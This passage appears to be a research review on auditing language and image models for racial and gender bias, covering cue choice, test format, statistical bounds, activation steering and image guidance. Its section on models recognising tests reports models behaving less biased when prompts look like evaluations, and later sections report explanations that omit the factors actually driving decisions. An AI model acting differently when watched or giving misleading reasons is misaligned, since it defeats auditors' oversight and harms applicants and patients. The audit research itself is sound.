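None of the experiments on models described here, including the PNAS study, followed anyone through a real job application. An employer's software may use its own instructions, filter out applicants before the model reads anything, and pass a shortlist to a recruiter who ignores the scores. A gap of a few points could disappear at any of these stages, or grow if the recruiter shares the model's bias.

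Swapping names also misses bias that arises from real differences between applicants, just as switching the sex on a patient's notes does. For example, a model that marks people down for a gap in employment may reject more women because more of them have taken time off to care for children. An employer would have to decide whether such a gap is relevant to the job.

One-off tests may miss biases that develop during use. In *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, Yildirim (2026) describes a game in which models assigned candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs and learned after each choice whether the hire had succeeded. All the candidates were equally likely to succeed. People who had played the game earlier tended to avoid a group for a job after one bad result, and the models were even more prone to develop such biases. An employer who stops hiring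 from a group after one failure never sees the successes that would correct the mistake. A hiring system that learns from past results could develop the same problem, and a counterfactual audit that clears the model's memory before every case cannot find it.

Experiments can show that a name or a description changed a model's answer, which is hard to prove from an employer's files. Counting the people who missed out on a job as a result requires records of real applicants, such as the 4 million applications analysed in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

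## How the design of a test changes its verdict

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3 70B preferred job candidates with women's names when researchers asked them to choose from a group. When the same models were given one candidate at a time, they suggested lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites this experiment as the clearest case of contradictory results for the same models. The two tasks differed in both the decision and the number of candidates presented, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Researchers have begun to study such effects by keeping the models and cases fixed and changing one feature of the test, such as the demographic cue, the form of the question or how obvious the comparison is.

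### Signalling race through dialect

Most audits signal race with a label or a name. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) signalled it only through dialect. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, and had 12 models complete sentences about the kind of person who would write each text. For example, one tweet began "I be so happy", and its translation began "I am so happy".

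When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top words included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". When they asked about people who wrote in African American English, without mentioning race, its top words included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also judged hypothetical trials in which a text by the defendant was the only evidence. They convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

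Training with human feedback seems to have improved only the models' open statements. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the rating of the words linked to African Americans rose from −0.2 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.0 in its successor, GPT-3.5. The rating of the words linked to the dialect barely changed, from −1.1 to −1.0.

The experiment showed that a model can pass an audit that names race and still judge people harshly for how they write. However, the models it tested are old, and courts would not decide cases from a tweet.

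### Four cues for the same group

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared dialect with other cues in 14.8 million prompts. In each prompt, a user asked whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request or whether someone had broken the law. The researchers chose questions whose correct answers do not depend on race or sex. They signalled the user's race in four ways:

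- a name, in a note such as "User name is Tyrone"
- an explicit label, such as "User is a Black male"
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- a translation of the question into African American English

They used the first three for gender as well. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the answer. If a model tells users to see a doctor in 60% of runs without a cue and in 70% with a Black-sounding name, the shift for that question is +10 percentage points. Measuring this over thousands of questions produced a list of shifts for each cue and race, and the researchers calculated how closely these lists correlated. A correlation of 1 means the shifts in two lists rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

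| Lists compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Users of the same race, different cues | 0.66 |
| Same race, names from different sources | 0.99 |
| Same race, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, earlier conversation and other cues | 0.7 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The choice of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than race did. But a correlation of 0.98 does not show that the models treated Black and White users equally, because the two lists would correlate perfectly even if a model suggested $2,000 less to every Black user.

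The researchers therefore also compared average answers for Black and White users in each of the nine combinations of model and task. In Llama's legal advice, Black users were less likely than White users to get a positive answer, and the size of the gap varied with the cue. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, Black users asking identical questions were more likely than White users to get a positive answer with some cues and less likely with others. Eight of the nine combinations contained at least one such reversal that random variation is unlikely to explain.

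Each combination offered several pairs of cues, so a single reversal is fairly easy to find. A better measure is how often an audit with only one cue would have disagreed with most of the other cues about which group fared better, which was 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right. Dialect disagreed with it most often, in six of the nine combinations, but dialect may be closer to how some users really write than a note about their name.

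One reason for the disagreement is that models often miss the subtler cues. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit label, but only 9.7% of the time from dialect and less than 2% from an earlier conversation. For names, the figure ranged from 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the source of the names.

Cues also change more than the apparent race of the user. Earlier conversations raised the reading level of the prompt and dialect lowered it, and reading level helped predict the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, but its answers varied more with dialect than the other models' answers did, probably because it was reacting to the language itself. The cause matters more to a developer trying to fix the problem than to the users. If Black patients are more likely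 to write in this dialect and get different advice for the same symptoms, the advice is biased whether or not the model has inferred their race.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 10.5 million responses from seven models and also found that the choice of cue can change an audit's findings. They report high correlations between cues, which seem to conflict with Tonneau and colleagues' figure of 0.66. The figures probably differ because Weeber and colleagues correlated the models' results on each task, which depend heavily on the questions, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the shifts that the cues caused. Weeber and colleagues also found that explicit labels produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues did, although users seldom introduce themselves with such labels.

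### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk tested the effect of the question's form using 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real crowdfunding campaigns. Names signalled the claimants' race and sex. Fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked them in groups and divided $10,000 among the claimants in a group.

In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. In the rankings, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places lower than White claimants, and the differences for Black and Hispanic claimants were not significant. The evidence for a reversal therefore comes mainly from Asian claimants, whose differences from White claimants are small and barely statistically significant in both the ratings and the rankings.

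Models divided the money less equally when the comparison was less obvious. When the appeals in a group were identical except for the names, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving each claimant a different story and rotating the names among the stories from one prompt to the next. The typical model then split the money equally among the races in 2% of prompts, and the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. The larger gap is about 5% of an equal share, which is $2,500 with four claimants.

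Some of this increase may be due to chance. Lukk's average, like the one in the police dispatch audit, ignores the direction of each gap, and different stories leave more room for chance differences than identical ones. The reason for a claimant's hardship had a much larger effect than the name. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those who had contributed to it, for instance by quitting a job.

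Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They presented 12 invented profiles in each area, each under 40 names. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. Including some additional tests, the experiment took 40,726 requests.

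The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three areas and three formats. Even if names had no effect, about two of 36 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. None remained significant after this correction.

Black applicants may have had a small advantage in ratings. They scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring, about half the difference Lukk found, and 0.045 points higher in lending. The researchers found no penalty in rankings, but their instructions allowed ties, so the result does not rule out a reversal when a model has to put one person ahead of another.

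The order of the list mattered about as much as any group difference. Being listed first among the four applicants improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest difference between groups was 0.049 standard deviations, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish which effect is larger. Rozado (2026) also found that being listed first helped candidates. An auditor can cancel this effect by rotating the order, but an employer's software may not rotate it. If the software always lists applicants alphabetically, the effect tends to favor applicants whose names come early in the alphabet.

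Vohra and Ravikiran also found an apparent bias that their own test had created. In an extra test with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants, but the test's schedule had paired more of the Black names with weak applications. When the researchers compared scores for the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

### How small a bias the test could detect

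A null result is informative only if the test could have found a bias large enough to matter. One way to check is a planted control, in which the auditor adds a disparity of known size and sees whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in the triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
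| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities. The intervals for the two smaller ones include zero, so the analysis could easily have missed a penalty as small as Lukk's 0.067 places. Because the researchers planted the disparities in the rankings, this control tests the statistics but not whether the models noticed the names.

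An equivalence bound is a limit on how large an undetected effect could be. The auditor chooses a margin in advance and then tests whether the effect is smaller than that margin. Vohra and Ravikiran used the differences that Lukk had found as their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. In the hiring rankings, Black and White applicants differed by 0.008 places, with a standard error of 0.027. The test uses a 90% confidence interval:

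0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to 0.052

The whole interval lies within the margin of ±0.067 places, so the test rules out a difference that large. The bound is the end of the interval farther from zero, 0.052 places, which would move an applicant by one place in about one ranking out of 19.

The researchers needed more data to get this result. Their original 150 groups of applications gave a bound of 0.174 places, which was too wide. They added 600 groups after seeing the first estimate, and disclosed that they had done so. They did not do the same for lending and triage, where the smallest differences they could reliably detect in the rankings were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so a penalty of 0.067 places could exist in either. The ranking bound holds only for hiring, while the ratings data rule out a difference of 0.090 points in all three areas.

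Lukk found a penalty of 0.067 places for Asian claimants. Even for hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking bound does not rule out the same penalty for Asian applicants, because it compares Black applicants with White ones.

### When models recognise a test

The easiest audit to interpret gives a model identical applications under different names, but models can often identify the purpose of such a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asked it to describe the purpose in its own words. The models described 89% of the requests with identical applications as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of the requests that hid the comparison by including applications of varying quality.

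The wording of this question also affected the answers. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the models chose a fairness test for 70% of the disguised requests and 74% of similar requests that contained no comparison between groups, so the list itself probably suggested the answer.

All five models tied the applicants in every transparent group, and also in every group where the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Equal ranks are the correct answer for identical applications, and a model could give them without detecting a bias test, so the ties do not show that the models were concealing preferences. Either way, the auditor learns little about how the models rank real applicants, whose applications are never identical.

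Two other experiments suggest that models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in a donation task for almost all of them, although most showed little sign of suspecting a test when they weren't told. The bias came from the models' own values rather than from anyone's race or sex, so the result is only indirect evidence about demographic bias.

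Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, measured which pronouns six open models linked with physical features such as long hair. When the prompts mentioned gender or contained test-like instructions, the models favoured "they" more and "he" less. Gao and Kreiss also made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, and the scores shifted and sometimes reversed. The models may have learned that text resembling a bias test tends to have neutral answers, and the researchers caution that these changes do not require the models to be aware of being tested.

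Passing a transparent test shows that a model can treat people equally when the comparison is obvious, but a hospital also needs to know what the model does when patients arrive one by one with different symptoms. Failing a transparent test is more informative, because it shows unequal treatment even under conditions that favour passing. For example, Grok 4.20 divided Lukk's money equally in only about a third of the obvious comparisons by race.

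### Why a null result does not prove that there is no bias

The null results are good evidence against large differences by name in these five models on these profiles. They don't show that current models are unbiased in general or that earlier audits measured only their own design. Vohra and Ravikiran themselves warn against treating their findings as proof that the models are fair.

Names are a weak cue to race, so an audit that relies on them can understate bias. In the experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, names usually produced similar answers for Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced different ones. Suppose a model treats Black applicants 6 percentage points worse when it infers their race, but can infer it from only a third of names. An audit using names would find a gap of 2 points and miss the 6-point gap for applicants whose race is clear from the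 rest of the application.

Minimal prompts can also hide bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first tested models with short hiring prompts that told them not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added details from a real company's careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

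Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap in three commercial models, but the gap returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. The models' explanations never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. An auditor who read the explanations instead of comparing the decisions would have found nothing wrong.

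Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring test used twelve profiles, too few to represent the variety of real applications. The shortlisting rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.3. The margin would have been nearly 6 points if every decision had been close to a coin toss, so the models must have given almost the same answer to each profile regardless of the name. This may mean that few of the profiles were borderline. In the experiments on eating disorders and police dispatch, bias appeared mainly in ambiguous cases.

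Finally, a test may miss a bias that is large enough to matter. The triage rankings could not reliably detect a penalty of 0.2 places, equivalent to one patient in five moving back a place in the queue. Similarly, the audit of pain treatment could not exclude a gap of several points in opioid prescriptions.

### Features of a sound audit

An audit should use several cues, starting with those the deployed system will receive. A triage note usually states the patient's sex, a job application usually gives a name, and a message to a chatbot shows how the user writes. Tonneau and colleagues recommend checking how strongly each cue signals the group and what else it changes, such as reading level. They also recommend reporting each cue's result separately, because an average could hide a penalty for dialect when names are treated equally.

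The auditor should also ask for the decision in several formats and rotate the order of any list. A hospital that uses a model to assign ESI levels should test those levels first, then test rankings if staff will also use the model to choose between waiting patients. When a question asks the model to agree or disagree with a statement, the auditor can also test the reversed statement. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way and found that the models rejected a disfavoured claim more strongly than they endorsed its opposite. A test with only one version of each statement would have missed this difference.

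Planted controls should include the smallest disparity that would matter to patients or applicants. If the analysis misses it, the auditor needs more cases before reporting a null result. The auditor should also confirm that each group's names appear equally often on strong and weak cases, including in any extra tests, since an imbalance there produced the false gap of 0.32 points.

The main test should use the deployed configuration, including the real instructions, surrounding documents, reasoning settings and model version. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows why the version matters. Facchini had models from five providers decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in name and university, and repeated the audit over 13 months. Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service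 a year later. In 2025 it offered founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more money than founders with White American names, but by 2026 this difference had disappeared. The overall pattern of nine differences changed more than chance would explain, although no single change passed the strictest test.

A replacement model can also show an old bias in a new way. DeepSeek's earlier model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more but funded them 33 points more often, so an auditor who looked only at the sums would have thought the bias had shrunk. A hospital should therefore record the exact model version with each audit and repeat the audit whenever that version changes. Since providers don't always give the notice they promise, the hospital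 should also regularly rerun a small set of cases to catch unannounced changes.

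## Associations that ordinary outputs do not show

A model can give the same answer to matched cases and still associate the groups involved with stereotypes. Training against discriminatory answers rewards only what the model writes, so it can change the answers without removing the associations the model learned from human text.

Suppose a simplified loan model calculates an applicant's risk from income and debt. It also holds a separate number for apparent race, which it adds to the risk only when the number exceeds 10. In an audit that compares applications differing only in the applicant's name, used to signal race, the number never exceeds 3, so both applications in each pair get the same decision. If the bank later adds addresses to the prompt and the number rises to 12 for some applicants, their decisions can change even though nobody has altered the model.

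Testing a mortgage model only by changing applicants' names can miss large disparities. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B approved applicants with Black-sounding and White-sounding names at similar rates when only the name changed. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model by changing the neighbourhood in 8,373 applications that real lenders had denied. The model received each application once with its original neighbourhood, which had many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the White versions. A bank that had tested only names would have missed this gap. The second experiment also stated the percentage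 of minority residents outright, and the prompts differed in other ways, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show why the gap appeared only in the second.

Other research suggests that safety training often hides stereotypes without removing them. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that this training suppressed stereotypes on tasks that looked like bias tests but not on other tasks. This fits the evidence that models often detect such tests. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes between hiding gender bias and removing it.

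### Word-association tests

The Implicit Association Test, from psychology, is one way to look for hidden stereotypes. People sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys. If they are faster when "men" shares a key with "career" than when it shares one with "family", psychologists infer that they associate men with careers.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, replaced the reaction times with a written task. The prompt gives a model two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a shuffled list of words about careers and family life. The model writes one of the names after each word. When there are equal numbers of both kinds of word and the model uses each name equally often, the score is:

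score = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

A score of 1 means that every choice followed the stereotype, −1 that every choice went against it, and 0 that the choices had no overall link to it. In one response, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave five of seven sciences to "boy" and five of seven humanities to "girl":

score = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A model that tossed a coin for each word would score at least this high about 9% of the time, so researchers average many responses.

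Bai and colleagues tested eight models and found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". The same model had looked almost unbiased on a standard test. For 98% of the ambiguous questions, it correctly answered that there was not enough information.

### Doubts about the score

Psychologists have long disputed what the human test measures. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) describe one view that people's scores reflect unconscious attitudes and another that they reflect which words and ideas people have often met together. The second view suits a language model better because the model learns from such patterns. Unlike the human test, the model's version doesn't measure speed. *Do Large Language Models Walk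 Their Talk?* (2025), which uses a similar test, warns readers to treat its scores as explicit word associations, not unconscious attitudes.

The words "black" and "white" can mean colours or races, and English links dark colours with bad things in many phrases that have nothing to do with people. According to *Aligned but Blind* (2025), safety training reduced explicit racial bias in Llama 3 70B but strengthened its association of "black" with negative words, guilt and weapons. The trained model seemed to process the ambiguous words as colours, so what it had learned about race did not affect its responses.

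Invalid answers can also distort the score if an analysis counts a model's refusal to sort the words, or its failure to follow the format, as evidence about its associations. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore analyses whether the model gave a valid answer separately from what it answered. With this method, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 differed widely on gender stereotypes, and some showed little or no effect.

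The score also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. Apsel and Jones ran 15 of the stereotype tests with and without reasoning:

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, while the Claude row compares one model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning did not weaken associations between words unrelated to social groups, so it may prompt some models to apply what they learned in safety training. Apsel and Jones caution that the models may be less biased in general or may only be better at this task.

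### Whether the associations predict decisions

A word-association score matters for safety only if it predicts what a model does in other tasks. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) makes this a condition for treating such scores as more than statistical patterns.

Bai and colleagues tested the link between word associations and decisions by having GPT-4 sort words and then make a related choice. For example, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and decided who should lead a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings. A one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical choice by 2.68. If the model made that choice 50% of the time at a score of 0, it would make it about 73% of the time at a score of 1.

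This link may be stronger in the experiment than in practice. GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so it could have matched its choice to the word list it had just written. The choices also closely resembled the word test and had no correct answer. GPT-4's answers were less biased when the researchers asked about one person at a time.

In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) adapted both tests to medicine and ran them on ten models. The association score averaged 0.38 and was highest for race, at 0.61. GPT-4o almost always linked Black patients with words such as "non-compliant". In the decision task, the models wrote short profiles of two patients and then chose, for instance, which was "adherent" and which "resistant". They followed the stereotype in 66.4% of valid answers, compared with the 50% expected without bias.

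The study's abstract says that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but the detailed results show the opposite. In the gender tests, a one-point rise in DeepSeek's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by 0.055. If the model made such a choice half the time at a score of 0, it would do so about 5% of the time at a score of 1. The odds ratios for race and types of healthcare are also far below 1. Jia and colleagues suggest that strong stereotypes trigger the models' safety training. A reversed label in the analysis could produce the same pattern, so other researchers should check the result before anyone relies on it in either direction.

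The averages by topic don't support a simple link between associations and biased decisions either. Associations about wealth and social class were strong (0.56), but decisions about them were the least biased. GPT-4o had the maximum association score for health insurance but leaned slightly against the stereotype in its decisions. Religion had a low association score (0.18) but the most biased decisions. A hospital could use high scores to choose which decisions to test, but it shouldn't take a low score as evidence that decisions are unbiased.

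### Changing the numbers inside a model

Open models allow a more direct test, because researchers can read and change their internal numbers. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Activation steering tests whether a pattern in these numbers can affect a decision:

1. Run pairs of prompts that differ only in the person's group, such as the same loan application under a Black-sounding and a White-sounding name.
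2. At one layer, subtract the numbers for the White version from those for the Black version, and average the differences over all pairs. The result is a direction that tracks race.
3. Add a multiple of this direction to the numbers for an application, or subtract it, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation.
4. Check whether the decision has changed.

If *h* is the list of numbers at a layer, *μ* the average difference and *α* the strength of the change, then:

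steered numbers = *h* + *αμ*

A negative *α* moves the application towards the White average.

Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications they had created. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income and loan, but one had a White-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-sounding names and 27.13% of those with Black-sounding names. It made different decisions within only 22 pairs, favouring the White applicant in 12 and the Black applicant in 10.

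Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two versions grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers steered 32 approved applications with White-sounding names towards the Black average. Steering in layers 18 to 24 at a strength of 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Steering applications with Black-sounding names towards the White average had much less effect. This asymmetry makes it less likely that steering had just broken the model, since an equally large change in the opposite direction should then have done similar damage.

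A strength of 40 is extreme. The average difference was about 1% as large as the full list of numbers the layer holds about the application, so this setting adds a change about 40% as large as that list. No ordinary name changes the numbers that much. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma's information about race can reverse a loan decision when researchers amplify it enough, but it does not measure how often this happens in use.

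The researchers also ran a placebo test with a direction taken from pairs of names of the same race. It flipped far fewer decisions, which suggests that the effect comes from race and not from just any change of name. But the placebo direction was also much shorter, so it disturbed the model less at the same strength. A placebo of equal length would be a fairer comparison. A further test has the same problem. When the researchers added the direction from layer 46 at layer 24, it flipped every approval at a strength of only 10. They concluded that the later layers amplify a meaningful signal about race, but a longer direction would have more effect at the same strength anyway.

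The results also varied between models. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best on applications with Black-sounding names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering made the output incoherent before it reliably changed decisions. *Silenced Biases* describes how steering can also stop models from refusing sensitive questions, so that auditors can see preferences that the refusals conceal.

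### Removing the group signal

Removing a signal gives better evidence about ordinary use than amplifying it. If a gap between groups shrinks when the signal is removed, the signal was probably causing the gap at its normal strength. Karvonen and Marks tested this on the hiring gaps that appeared when they added realistic details about an employer. These gaps favoured Black and female candidates, including in Gemma 3 12B. Tripathy and Buckmann had steered the same model into denying loans by moving applications towards the Black average. The direction of a steering effect in one task therefore does not reliably predict which group a model will disadvantage in another.

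Karvonen and Marks first looked for a simpler cause. Some of their prompts included Meta's careers page, which praised diversity, so they deleted every such phrase. The gaps in three commercial models stayed about the same size.

They then edited the internal numbers of four open models. As in steering, they found a direction for race and one for sex, using invented scenarios instead of the résumés. They calculated the average position of each group along each direction and moved every candidate to the midpoint. For example, if White candidates averaged 6 and Black candidates averaged 2, the edit would set everyone to 4:

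edited numbers = original numbers − (position − midpoint) × direction

Applying this at every layer and every word reduced the gaps from as much as 11 percentage points to below 2.5, and usually below 1. In prompts that had caused no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college. The models favoured candidates affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. Editing with a direction for race found in unrelated scenarios removed most of this gap. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race, and not only responding to the colleges' prestige or the subjects they are known for. The edit also has an advantage over deleting names, which would have left the college in place.

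Editing lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Customers who use a model through an online service usually can't edit its internal numbers, so they would depend on the provider to do it. In triage, erasing the patient's sex would have the same drawback as hiding it from the notes. The method suits hiring better, because sex and race are seldom relevant there.

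### Reasons that leave out the group

A hospital or employer may not detect a model's bias by reading its explanations. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or sex in the explanations they checked. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with the same résumés, tested whether models mention the details that sway their decisions. The researchers had one language model suggest such details, then created versions of each case with and without them. Seven models decided on job interviews, loans and university places, and explained their reasoning. The researchers called a bias unstated if the models cited the detail in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

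In hiring, five of the seven models had an unstated preference for women, and five had an unstated preference for candidates with Black-sounding names. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points, smaller than the 6 to 12 in the earlier study. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to step-by-step reasoning and regard their figures as lower bounds. However, they stopped some tests early when an effect looked strong, which tends to exaggerate its size. All the résumés were for software engineering, so the results may not hold for nursing or truck driving.

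A model's explanations for its loan decisions can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from majority religions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its stated reason for rejecting one was the applicant's debts, while its stated reason for approving the other was that good credit outweighed the same debts. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

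xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was more open. It mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Grok sometimes mentioned a demographic detail only to call it irrelevant, so a mention doesn't prove that the detail affected the decision, just as silence doesn't prove that it had no effect. The language model that checked the explanations for such mentions agreed with human readers 84% of the time.

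A model can also give more reasons for denying one group than another when it denies both at similar rates. In the neighbourhood experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Mistral 7B denied almost the same share of applications from minority and White neighbourhoods. But when it denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority version. The difference was significant in 12 of 15 combinations of state and group. Such differences were small in Llama 3.1 8B, at most 2.46 reasons against 2.27, but applicants use these reasons to decide what to fix before they apply again. Instructions to avoid bias widened the gap in how often the models gave "Other", a reason that does not help an applicant know what to change.

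## Image generators in medicine and policing

An image generator has to fill in a person's sex, age and skin colour when the prompt doesn't specify them, so its stereotypes are easier to count than a language model's. Whether these stereotypes endanger anyone depends on how people use the images.

### How a diffusion model can exaggerate an imbalance

A diffusion model that had learned the distribution of its training pictures perfectly would reproduce their proportions. If 75% of the pictures captioned "surgeon" showed men, about 75% of the surgeons it generated would be men. Even that proportion could misrepresent real surgeons, because pictures on the internet are not a representative sample of the workforce.

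Guidance, a setting that makes pictures match their description more closely, can push the proportion further. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the description and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without description + *w* × (estimate with description − estimate without description)

Here *w* is the strength of the guidance. When *w* is 1, the description has its ordinary effect. Higher values give clearer pictures with less variety, because they push each picture towards what is most typical of the description.

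An idealised case shows the effect on proportions. Let *a* be the odds that a picture of a person shows a man when the model has no description, and *b* the odds when the description is "surgeon" and *w* is 1. Then:

odds of a man with guidance = *a* × (*b* ÷ *a*)ʷ

If men and women appear equally often overall, *a* is 1, and if 75% of surgeons are men, *b* is 3. At a strength of 2, the odds rise to 9 to 1, so 90% of the surgeons are men. At 7.5, a common setting, the odds exceed 3,700 to 1, so almost none of the surgeons are women. Real generators do not follow this formula exactly. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) used a strength of 7.5, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium still drew women in 30% of the study's pictures.

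Guidance can sometimes favour the minority. Suppose 60% of all pictures of people show men, but only 55% of those captioned "scientist" do. Men are still the majority, but the word "scientist" makes a man slightly less likely than usual, and guidance exaggerates that difference. At a guidance strength of 7.5, the formula gives only 24% men.

Researchers would have to vary guidance and compare the results with the training images to find out how much it contributes. Gupta and Brown warn that changing guidance can substantially alter the demographics of the output, but they kept it at 7.5 throughout.

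### Pictures of people at work

Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, using four generations of Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open image generators. They used a program to label each face as male or female, and its labels matched those of one of the researchers on 48 of 50 pictures. Gupta and Brown compared women's share of the pictures with their share of the US workforce.

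| Model, oldest first | Pictures showing men | Shortfall of women, all 20 jobs (percentage points) | Shortfall of women, ten traditionally female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 | 41.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 | 39.8 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 | 45.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 | 26.0 |

The newest model was the least skewed, but its predecessor was the most skewed, so a newer version is not necessarily fairer. Besides exaggerating job stereotypes, some models reversed the real gender balance of a job. Women are 82% of US social workers, yet three of the four models drew men in 71% to 80% of pictures of social workers.

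The share of men also varied across five wordings of the description, with a standard deviation of 10 to 13 percentage points, but much of this variation may be due to chance. Each wording had only 20 pictures per job and model, and with so few pictures, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points when men and women are equally likely.

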